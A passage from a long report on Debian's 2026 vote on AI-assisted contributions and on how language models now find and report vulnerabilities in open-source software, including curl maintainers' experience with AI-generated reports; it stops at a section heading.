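| 1. Ban through the Social Contract (Geiger) | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden in Debian's own work; upstream repairs exempt | Forbidden if a Debian contributor uses AI to adapt the repair | Unclear |
| 2. Allow with conditions (Nussbaum) | Allowed | Allowed; disclose significant use | Allowed; disclose significant use | Allowed; disclose significant use | Allowed; disclose significant use |
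| 3. Reject as far as practical (Jackson) | Discouraged; disclose | Forbidden | Discouraged; disclose | Discouraged; disclose | Written comments forbidden; analysis discouraged |
| 4. Accept for Debian work (Bécue) | Allowed | Allowed; label it | Allowed; label it | Allowed; label it | Allowed; label it |
| 5. Responsible use (Haber), adopted | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 6. Cautious approach (Frost) | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged |
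| 7. Created by humans (Spreemann) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden in Debian's own work; upstream repairs exempt | Forbidden if AI writes the adaptation | Analysis allowed; written comments forbidden |
| 8. Climate statement (Levsen) | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged |

Geiger's ban covered Debian's packages, websites, documentation, translations and official communication, as well as the software the project writes itself. His preamble exempted upstream projects and "upstream patches/security fixes". In the Exim case, Andreas Metzler could have taken the upstream repair even if Jeremy Harris had written it with a model, but could not have used a model to adapt it to Debian's older version. The security team would also have had to write its advisories without AI, since an advisory is official communication. Individual bug reports were not on Geiger's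 list, but he described the list as incomplete.

The exemption for security fixes was also weaker than it looked, because Geiger put it only in the preamble, not in the paragraph he wanted to add to the Social Contract. That paragraph banned "direct contributions", which he defined as packaging, native software and similar work, so an unmodified upstream fix would probably have remained acceptable. But he also wrote there that other categories, such as upstream projects written with LLMs, "may be included at a later date". This could mean either that Debian might later accept such projects or that it might extend the ban to them. Extending the ban would have mattered a great deal for security, because most repairs come from upstream.

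Ian Jackson's option applied its strictest rule to messages rather than code. It asked everyone to avoid LLMs but accepted that a complete ban was impractical, and it allowed AI-written code if the contributor disclosed it and the maintainer did not refuse it. But people had to write their own messages to others, including bug reports, mailing-list posts and discussions on Salsa, Debian's site for sharing code. A researcher who had a model write up a real and dangerous flaw would have broken the Code of Conduct, while a developer who submitted a disclosed AI-written repair with a note they wrote themselves would not. Moderators could have made narrow exceptions.

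One reason to treat messages this way is that a maintainer can test a patch but has to read a report to know whether it is useful, and people can use a model to produce long reports with very little effort. But the rule would have applied to good reports as well as bad ones.

Gard Spreemann's option would have kept AI output out of packages, patches and bug reports, but expressly left contributors free to explore, research, analyse and critique with a model. It drew on the rules of two upstream projects, GCC and Rust. Under it, the volunteer in the earlier example could have used AI to find the missing length check, as long as she wrote the report and the fix herself. A reviewer could have asked a model whether a backport changed anything besides the flaw, as long as the reviewer wrote the comments. Of the texts that banned AI-written code, only this one clearly protected searching and reviewing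 with AI.

Critics found the rule's boundary odd. According to *Programming and GR 2026 002*, it would apparently have let a contributor have an LLM do a job and then redo it by hand. Redoing a large program would take real work, but a contributor could retype a small security repair in a minute, and the LLM might still have devised it. Retyping would also do little for provenance if the model had copied the lines from someone else.

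Mahinovs (2026), in *Optimistic take on AI*, made two further objections. Because Spreemann exempted upstream work, a person could write code with AI outside Debian and package it for Debian the next day. The rule would also have stopped people from writing bug reports in their own language and translating them with modern services, which use LLMs.

Sending security repairs upstream is less of a loophole than Mahinovs suggests. A Debian developer who does this with an AI-written repair submits it to the people who maintain the program and know its code best, and if they accept it, other distributions benefit too. Geiger's or Spreemann's option would have had its clearest effect on native code such as dpkg. A person at Debian would have had to write the repair for a flaw there, because there is no upstream to supply one.

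The remaining options would have left all five jobs open to AI. Nussbaum and Bécue wanted contributors to label AI-assisted work. Tobias Frost discouraged use of the tools but made disclosure voluntary, and stated that maintainers could refuse AI-assisted contributions. Mahinovs objected that with that combination, people might not mention AI for fear of having a useful security patch rejected. Levsen acknowledged in his climate statement that LLM use is hard or impossible to detect and that Debian cannot impose a policy on the projects it packages.

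Geiger accepted that enforcement could be difficult too. He called his ban a statement of intent and trusted developers to follow it in good faith. Bécue seconded Geiger's proposal so that it could go on the ballot, but argued in his own option that a ban seemed unenforceable. If both were right, the ban would have mostly restricted conscientious people, including those who would have checked an AI-written fix carefully.

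### The August vote

Voting ran from 15 to 28 August. Debian's voters rank the options, and the project secretary compares each option with every other one. An option drops out if it does not beat "None of the above" by the required margin. Most options needed a simple majority, but Geiger's change to the Social Contract needed a three-to-one majority.

Debian (2026) counted votes from 425 of the 1,045 eligible developers, a turnout of about 41 per cent. The ban lost to "None of the above" by 257 votes to 144. That was well short of half, and with that many voters the ban would have needed about 300. Jackson's option also failed, by 230 votes to 176.

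Haber's proposal, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", beat every other option in direct comparisons. Nussbaum's proposal came closest, while the ban lost to Haber's by 287 to 115. Haber's and Nussbaum's proposals both allowed AI-assisted contributions and differed mainly in how many new conditions Debian should attach.

A narrow majority of voters apparently found a ban on AI output acceptable if the alternative was no decision, but more voters wanted something else. Spreemann's ban on AI output beat "None of the above" by 213 to 192 and Geiger's ban by 230 to 95. It lost to Haber's text by 251 to 139, and to the other four options still in the running.

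Spreemann's proposal protected the search for flaws, but it also left the Social Contract unchanged and gave contributors more freedom in general, so any of these could explain why voters preferred it.

### Did developers vote on security?

Geiger cited security as a reason to keep AI output out. He wrote that people choose Debian because it is "reliable and secure", and associated LLMs with moving fast and breaking things. Haber mentioned productivity and volunteers' limited time. None of the eight texts based its argument on LLMs' ability to find flaws, and none mentioned attackers who might use the same models.

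In the debate, Nussbaum asked whether Debian should ignore reports that come from proprietary analysis tools. The question is awkward for supporters of a ban because developers still need to repair a flaw even if they dislike how someone found it. A supporter could consistently answer that Debian should read the report but write its own repair, which is roughly Spreemann's position.

Mahinovs argued that if unclear copyright is a reason to ban AI output, a consistent project would also refuse upstream software that contains such output, and even reject every security fix for a flaw that someone found with AI. He thought this absurd, and used it to show that Geiger's exemption for upstream software was inconsistent.

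Geiger's argument works better for code than for flaws. An AI-written patch in the kernel raises the same copyright questions as one in a Debian package, so he had to defend treating them differently on practical grounds. Copyright protects the way a program is written, not the fact that a length check is missing. A person who learns of that fact from a model and writes the repair independently has not copied the model's code. Debian could therefore refuse AI-written repairs on legal grounds and still accept human-written repairs for flaws that AI found.

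Other developers explained their votes without discussing security. In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Hertzog (2026) wrote that he would make LLMs disappear if he could, because he did not think their benefits outweighed their drawbacks. But he ranked Nussbaum's and Bécue's permissive options highest and the three most restrictive ones below "None of the above". He expected LLMs to help some newcomers learn packaging, and feared that refusing LLMs would make it harder to attract contributors.

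Hertzog also reported that some Debian contributors would probably stop if the project forbade LLMs, and that others would probably leave if it accepted them. Either loss could affect security indirectly, because volunteers do most of the triage and backporting. He gave no numbers for either group, so his account does not show which decision would have lost Debian more of that work.

In *Debian and the sirens*, joey (2026), a former developer, was sure that he would have left Debian if he had not already quit twelve years earlier. He had written debhelper, a tool that reduced long, repetitive packaging scripts to a few lines. He feared that LLMs would remove the incentive for such reforms, because people could generate the repetitive parts instead of getting rid of them. He also thought that Debian might come to depend on proprietary software for its development. If he is right about the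 scripts, maintainers will have more packaging code to check and repair in the long run, even if each maintainer works faster today.

The public record of the decision contains little from the security team. None of the past and present members named so far (Salvatore Bonaccorso, Florian Weimer and Yves-Alexis Perez) wrote in the February thread or proposed or seconded an option. Their silence there is not evidence of what they thought, and other members may have spoken elsewhere. The ballot was secret, as Hertzog notes, so the count does not reveal how the team voted. Debian's developers rejected a ban, but the result does not show that concern about security decided the outcome.

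### What the adopted text requires

Haber's text neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. Contributors must still understand, review and test what they submit, and they remain responsible for it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, points out that these requirements add no new check. A security team member who reads a patch for the stable release has only the patch itself as evidence, just as they did a year earlier.

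The text also leaves open whether a maintainer may refuse a contribution merely because the contributor made it with AI. *Debian General Resolution* (2026), Nussbaum's AI-assisted comparison of the options, lists the point as unaddressed. Hertzog wanted a further statement that each maintainer and team could set its own ban. If some do, volunteers may be able to contribute AI-written repairs to some packages but not others.

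The provision on embargoed information concerns security most directly. Contributors should not disclose such information to third-party AI services unless they have explicit authorisation and Debian's security and privacy requirements allow it. The same applies to private messages, cryptographic keys and passwords.

This is more permissive than Nussbaum's February draft, which ruled out all generative AI for confidential material. He said he was worried that the tool's provider would receive the information, which does not happen when a contributor runs an open-weight model on a private computer. By August he had narrowed the restriction to tools that send data to untrusted providers. Bécue's option similarly ruled out cloud-based AI, and Frost's asked contributors to take particular care. Haber's wording also leaves local models available.

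Geiger, Jackson and Spreemann included no rule on what people may enter into a model. Someone handling a flaw under embargo could therefore have pasted a confidential report into a hosted chatbot, asked for an explanation and written the repair by hand without clearly breaking Geiger's new rule, though the embargo itself would still have been a reason not to. A ban on contributions covers only a model's output, so a project that wants to protect embargoed flaws also needs a rule on what people enter.

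Under Haber's rule, a Debian maintainer in Metzler's position during the Exim repair could use a local model to prepare the backport before the flaw became public, but would need authorisation to send the patch to a hosted one. Haber's text does not specify who can give that authorisation. The restriction would no longer apply once the flaw was public.

The rule doesn't apply to most flaws, because their details are public by the time Debian starts work on them. Embargoed flaws can be serious, though, and the rule slows down only the people who follow it. It also doesn't bind researchers outside Debian, so if one of them finds a flaw with a hosted model, the provider has the information before Debian does.

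Pogorelec treats the provision as a firm prohibition and supports it with a figure from the security company GitGuardian, which counted 28.65 million new passwords and other secrets in public GitHub code in 2025. She acknowledges that this measures a related kind of carelessness, not the disclosure of confidential reports to AI services. The figure makes it plausible that people will carelessly disclose confidential reports too, but it doesn't measure how often Debian's contributors do.

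Haber's text also covers large-scale work. A contributor who has a model search thousands of packages and wants to file hundreds of bug reports should first seek agreement within the project, and a person must oversee the process and answer for the results. Debian already expected this of anyone planning a mass filing. The requirement could delay a large batch of genuine reports, but it also lets maintainers question the method before the reports reach them. A contributor who has found one serious flaw can write to the security team at once, without such a discussion.

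## How well do language models find vulnerabilities in open-source code?

Language models now find serious flaws in some of the most carefully checked open-source programs. CyberGym, an academic benchmark, tests them on known vulnerabilities. Models found under 20% of these in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Descriptions of these flaws may have been in the models' training data, so searches for unknown flaws in current code are better evidence.

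### How a model searches

A researcher gives the model the source code, some instructions and an isolated computer on which it can run commands. Ordinary software around the model, which developers call a harness, starts it, passes it files and collects the results. Systems differ, but the work usually goes roughly like this:

1. Read. The model works out how the program is organised and where data from strangers enters it, for instance in a network message or an image file.
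2. Propose a flaw. It might suspect that the program copies a message into a fixed space without checking the message's length.
3. Build. It compiles the program with a memory-error detector, which stops the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't.
4. Test. It writes an input that ought to trigger the flaw and runs the program on it.
5. Discard. If nothing goes wrong, it changes the input or drops the idea.
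6. Report. It describes what remains, with the location, a severity rating, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the test input.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a harness that divides the search among many copies of Claude. *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes how OpenAI uses "scout" and "analyst" agents for the search and a separate stage for validation. Google's Big Sleep reproduces each flaw on its own before a human expert checks it, according to Çelebi's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025).

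Testing matters because a model can write a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist. A crash under the detector is much stronger evidence, although the test may have called a function in a way that no real program would. Many serious flaws never cause a crash, so the model must demonstrate them another way, such as by logging in without a password.

### What older tools find

Programmers already had two common ways to automate the search. One is fuzzing, in which a tool runs the program on millions of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing is good at finding memory errors in code that reads files or network messages, and each crash comes with an input that reproduces it. But random inputs rarely reach code that runs only under an unusual combination of conditions, and a fuzzer normally misses errors that don't crash the program.

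Static analysis tools check source code for patterns of known mistakes without running it. They can cover every line with little computation and are useful for finding recurring errors, such as passing a user's text straight into a database query. But they raise many false alarms and have no patterns for mistakes unique to one program.

A language model can read code as a static analyser does and test it as a fuzzer does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning* reports that Anthropic describes the tool as tracing data through the source code and working out how components interact. This helps when each part of a program looks correct and the flaw lies in how the parts fit together. *Project Glasswing* (Kearns, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw that five million automated tests had missed in FFmpeg,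 a widely used audio and video library. But a model can skip a file, or miss in one run a flaw it would find in the next, so projects have good reason to keep their fuzzers running.

Anthropic (2026) lists flaws that its models found in open-source software, which gives some idea of the kinds they find. Of the 95 CVE records on the list on 2 November, about seven in ten concern memory errors. Most of these are writes past the end of a buffer or uses of memory the program had already released, the same kind of mistake as the Exim flaw in May. The rest include login checks that an attacker can bypass, database queries that an attacker can alter and digital signatures that a library fails to verify. A fuzzer would miss most of these other flaws because the program keeps running normally.

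The mix also depends on which projects Anthropic searched. The encryption library wolfSSL, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice account for 37 of the 95 records. All three consist mostly of C or C++ code, and memory errors are common in those languages.

A fuzzer would probably have missed Debian's 2006 OpenSSL flaw too, because the altered library ran normally and its keys looked random. Finding such a flaw requires understanding what the deleted lines were for.

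### One finding, from search to CVE

In the months before May 2026, Anthropic had Mythos Preview scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, including wolfSSL, an encryption library that Anthropic says billions of devices use. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by an authority that browsers and other programs trust, and an encryption library has to check that signature. The model found that wolfSSL could accept forged certificates, so an attacker could run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The flaw, which involves no crash, is publicly recorded as CVE-2026-5194.

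Mythos Preview then built a working demonstration. In Anthropic's usual process, people at an outside security firm, or occasionally at Anthropic, reproduce the finding and rate its severity again. They check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report to the maintainers. By 22 May the wolfSSL flaw had a patch and a CVE identifier, and Anthropic lists it as critical.

No distribution had to take part, so one that banned AI would have received the same repair as everyone else.

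### A contest with planted flaws

It is hard to know how many flaws a search of real software has missed. The US defence research agency DARPA avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting flaws in real C and Java projects. Seven finalist teams built systems to find and patch these flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, calls the August 2025 final the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability analysis.

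In the AIxCC final, the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA reported this as 86% found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 77% and 61% for the final. Both sets of percentages reflect the same counts of found and patched flaws, but the presentation divides by 70 planted flaws, while the higher percentages fit a total of 63.

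The teams also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, six in C and twelve in Java. Maintainers found and fixed one of the C flaws in parallel. The systems produced 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java. They did much better at repairing planted flaws, which suggests that success in the contest may not carry over fully to ordinary maintenance.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, which is not the cost per flaw found, because a task could also be patching a flaw or assessing a static-analysis report, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in all on computing and LLMs to analyse 54 million lines of code, and they found 72 planted and real flaws. That is roughly $5,000 per flaw, including the cost of seven teams searching the same code.

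DARPA later offered finalists up to $1.4 million in bonuses for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 flaws by the time the programme ended in March 2026.

### Searches of real software

Google had begun looking for unknown flaws in real programs before the contest ended. According to Google Project Zero (2024), Big Sleep found a memory error in October 2024 in SQLite, a database engine used in many other programs. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Big Sleep later found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which Google said only attackers had known about, according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*.

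In August 2025 Google announced the first 20 vulnerabilities reported by its AI agent Big Sleep, mostly in open-source programs such as FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. Google has since used Big Sleep with another AI tool, CodeMender, to find and fix flaws in its Chrome browser, according to Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*.

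Searches in 2026 found far more flaws. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. Anthropic said that after a month it and these partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

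Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, but they can follow Anthropic's own scan of open-source software more closely. The table combines figures from Anthropic with those that Coopersmith (2026) copied from the company's public dashboard in May for *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The May figures for human checks cover only findings that the model rated high or critical.

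| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people checked | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Real flaws among those | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |

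The public records include flaws in the nginx web server, OpenSSL, PostgreSQL, the Linux kernel and Exim, all of which Debian ships. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview, the oldest flaw the model had found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

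In November 2026, OpenAI announced that one automated run on the Linux kernel had found and validated 948 flaws that could let an ordinary user take control of a machine. The system also generated patches for them. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices for using the model, or about $1,280 per flaw. That excludes the salaries of the people who built the system and the time kernel developers need to review its patches. The system identified 1,724 flaws in all, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

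The number of CVEs in the Linux kernel has also risen steeply. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a kernel maintainer, counted an average of around 500 per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, according to TechSpot (2026). The number rose to about 1,000 starting with version 7.0 and passed 1,500 for 7.2. AI tools found most of the recent ones. The vast majority were low-priority or affected obsolete drivers and features, so the count is a poor measure of how much risk the tools have removed.

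### How reliable are the numbers?

Anthropic's 94.2% is the share of checked findings that outside security firms considered real. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the firms had checked only about 17% of the candidates, so the figure does not cover the rest. A bug also counted as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers were unlikely to fix it, perhaps because an attacker could not normally reach the code.

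Maintainers can therefore reject a finding that counts towards the 94.2%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the developers of curl, a program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had nine left to assess. No human had reviewed those reports first, and one project is not a representative sample, but the result suggests that the firms' figure overstates how many findings maintainers would consider vulnerabilities.

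The number of patches is firmer evidence, because a maintainer who releases one has usually accepted that something was wrong. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, or about 12%. This is a minimum, since many reports were recent and patches take time. Another 3,006 reports had received some acknowledgement but no patch that Anthropic knew of. That number may be somewhat higher, because it assumes that everyone who released a patch also replied, while Anthropic's patch count includes patches from maintainers who never did.

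VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 fixes and called the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen says the counts differ because VulnCheck used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the 629 includes all the patches Anthropic knows maintainers have released. VulnCheck got a result more favourable to Anthropic in a separate search of public records, where it found 442 CVEs that it could attribute to the company, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026 up to early November.

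Claude also overrates severity. In the May sample, it rated 1,752 findings high or critical, and reviewers confirmed 1,094 of them (62.4%) as high or critical. Cornelißen cites a later comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Some of the high ratings are expected, because Anthropic sends serious-looking findings for review first. But a maintainer who followed Claude's ratings would still put many moderate flaws ahead of more urgent work.

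Another problem is duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as second records of the company's own findings. VulnCheck suggests instead that they are flaws other people found and fixed while Anthropic waited. It counted about 1,650 duplicates among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, which is more than a fifth. VulnCheck compared them with all 37,966 candidates, which gives 4.4%, but Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate only after entering it in the ledger. The November dashboard showed fewer reports than October's partly because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates.

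Other parties often find the same flaws, a pattern security researchers call rediscovery. About a third of the kernel flaws in OpenAI's run were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). In an earlier review of the ledger, VulnCheck noted that the security company AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. Another security company, Calif, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in the PHP programming language, and Wiz found the same flaw independently, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

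Schneier (2026) complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic now publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it enters in the ledger. Once it releases the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint. Until then, readers have to trust the company that the finding is real.

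### How much expertise does a search need?

Finding vulnerabilities now takes much less expertise. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Code tool to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, including one that had gone unnoticed for 23 years. "I have never found one of these in my life before," he said, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. Carlini is not a beginner, but his comment suggests that the model supplied skills he lacked.

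According to Bugcrowd, the security company Theori's AI system needed a single prompt and about an hour to find Copy Fail, the kernel flaw that Linux users were still waiting to have fixed in April. The single prompt understates the expertise involved, because Theori had already built the system.

Sorting the results takes far more human work. Anthropic employs six outside firms to do it and says human review still limits its pace. It had not yet reported some confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity. Cornelißen's publication runs a much smaller AI-assisted search and checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. This rate is far higher than Anthropic's, but a small team can choose projects that respond quickly, and the team has an interest in presenting its method favourably.

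A volunteer at a distribution could therefore list many possible flaws with little effort, then spend weeks working out which ones to report. A model can help by reproducing the flaws, but someone who knows the program still has to judge whether an attacker could reach the code in practice.

### Who can use the strongest models?

AI companies restrict access to their most capable bug-finding models because attackers could use them too. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, only to selected customers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026). Anthropic lets business customers use Claude Security to scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive the findings but can't use the model directly, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. SecurityWeek reports that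 each finding comes with a category, a suggested fix, and ratings for severity and confidence.

In October 2026, Anthropic opened a free service for open-source projects called OSS Scanner. The company's strongest models regularly scan enrolled projects, and maintainers receive the reports without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as intended for established, security-critical projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Projects that don't enrol may still receive reports through Anthropic's slower process.

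OpenAI started a similar programme in June with the security company Trail of Bits. In OpenAI's programme, engineers review the findings first and also help patch the flaws, according to *Patch the Planet* (2026). Anthropic has also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their projects. Google is contributing money through the open-source security initiatives Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF.

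A project with a strict AI policy might have to refuse some of these offers. Pop!_OS, secureblue and Gentoo restrict more than code. To enroll in a service that sends unreviewed reports written by a model, each would have to make an exception or receive the reports somewhere its policy doesn't apply. Projects that restrict only code, such as QEMU and NetBSD, could accept the reports and have people write the fixes.

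These services also suit upstream projects better than distributions. OSS Scanner typically excludes forks, which are modified copies of another project's code, unless they are distinct enough to qualify on their own. A Debian package with a few local patches is not quite a fork, but a scan of the original program would miss a flaw in those patches, like the one in the OpenSSL case. A program written for Debian itself, such as dpkg, might qualify because so many people depend on it.

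Open-weight models avoid these restrictions, but the evidence on how well they find flaws is thinner. TechSpot reported in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had recently helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Z.ai has generally published the weights of its GLM models. The result suggests that useful bug-finding is no longer limited to a few American companies' restricted models. But TechSpot gives no cost, rate of false findings or comparison on the same code, so it's unclear how far GLM-5.3 trails those models.

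### Searching needs no permission

A project that publishes its source code can't control who has a model read it. In 2025 the independent researcher Sean Heelan found CVE-2025-37899, a flaw in the Linux kernel's code for sharing files over a network, by sending requests to OpenAI's o3 model. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* reports that he used no harness and gave the model no tools. He had been auditing that code himself, and his knowledge of it helped, but he didn't need an account with the kernel project or its permission to use AI.

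Like the policies of Gentoo and QEMU, Geiger's ban would not have affected such a search. An attacker or a researcher outside Debian could still have searched any of its packages.

A ban could still make a difference where outsiders have little reason to look. The 680 projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November are a small fraction of the software in Debian. Other companies are searching too, but they also tend to start with popular and critical software. Obscure packages, Debian's own scripts and its patches to other people's programs may have to wait for a volunteer who knows they exist. A rule as broad as Chimera Linux's could discourage that volunteer from running the search.

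## Can maintainers keep up, and does AI help them fix what is found?

Finding flaws is no longer the slowest part of open-source security. By November 2026 maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The fullest account of what maintainers face comes from curl, a program for transferring data, whose founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes publicly about the reports it gets. Unlike most programs in Debian, curl has customers who pay for support, so some of its developers can work on it full time, but the reports still nearly overwhelmed them.

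### Curl's bad reports and its good ones

Curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019 through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In 2025 the rewards attracted a growing number of worthless reports, or "slop", from people who had a chatbot write up a flaw that did not exist. Someone on the security team had to read each report to find that out.

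Stenberg tried several ways to stop this, according to LWN's summary of a talk he gave. He used a form to ask reporters whether AI had helped them, but they answered honestly only the first three or four times. He banned people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public helped, but not enough. The ban resembled Pop!_OS's rule for issues, and curl's experience suggests that strangers will evade such a rule, at least when they hope to be paid.

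Other people were already using AI to find real flaws in curl. In one week of December 2025, curl received six reports; two were clearly slop and one described a real problem. AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. When curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

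The project briefly took reports on GitHub, decided this was a mistake, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards (Stenberg, 2026). Later reports were much better. By April, slop was no longer a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Reports came in at about twice the rate of 2025, and 15 to 16% of them described a confirmed vulnerability, a slightly higher share than in 2024.

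Better models were probably the main cause of the improvement, since so many projects saw it at once, though ending the bounty also removed one motive for sending junk. Developers from 27 other projects, including Python, git and Wireshark, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, noticed it too. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he told The Register in March, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*.

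Good reports take longer to handle than bad ones. Stenberg has to verify the claim, assess its importance, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, write an advisory, and discuss everything with the researcher and the rest of the team. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. He was working longer hours than ever, and his wife had become worried about him.

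Stenberg apologised to contributors in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes. A week later, 18 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

Curl then refused all vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) said this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected, and no emergency forced them to break the pause. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had.

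Stenberg's team learned of the year's worst flaw in September. Luna Tong of Anthropic had used the company's OSS Scanner to find that a malicious server could, under rare conditions, run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file with curl. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six, and shipped the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

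Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess and fix them, and that distributions can follow the fixes earlier. He concedes that this also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws. More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so Debian maintainers and attackers can now see most reports on the same day.

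### When is a report a false positive?

Curl enrolled in OSS Scanner in late October, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one automated email. After several days of work, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. VulnCheck had counted six while the assessment was still under way. The maintainers classed 36 others as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. In the remaining case, the proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about.

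Only five of the scanner's findings (about 11%) were vulnerabilities, but 41 (about 91%) identified something that curl's developers thought worth correcting. The 91% is close to the 94% that Anthropic's outside reviewers reported for the company's findings in general. Curl had also recently tightened its criteria for calling something a vulnerability, which lowers the 11% figure.

Earlier searches had similar results. In May, Claude Mythos Preview produced a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. The security team accepted one, called another an ordinary bug and found that the other three were limitations already documented. An engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, then spent a week on the code and reported 22 issues. By 12 June, the curl project was treating one of them as a vulnerability.

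More remained to find than these results might suggest. Curl had already fixed between 200 and 300 bugs found with other AI tools, and by November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In April Stenberg had expected about 50 for the whole year. Engineers at the security company AISLE account for 35 curl CVEs over roughly a year. They have also written several dozen changes to curl, so at least some of the finders help with the fixing.

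Opponents of AI often tell Stenberg to ignore the slop. He answers that the reports are now mostly accurate and that ignoring a real flaw leaves users vulnerable, whoever or whatever found it. He also says that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. A project with curl's workload that strictly refused AI-written reports would have hardly any left to read.

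### The kernel team asks for patches

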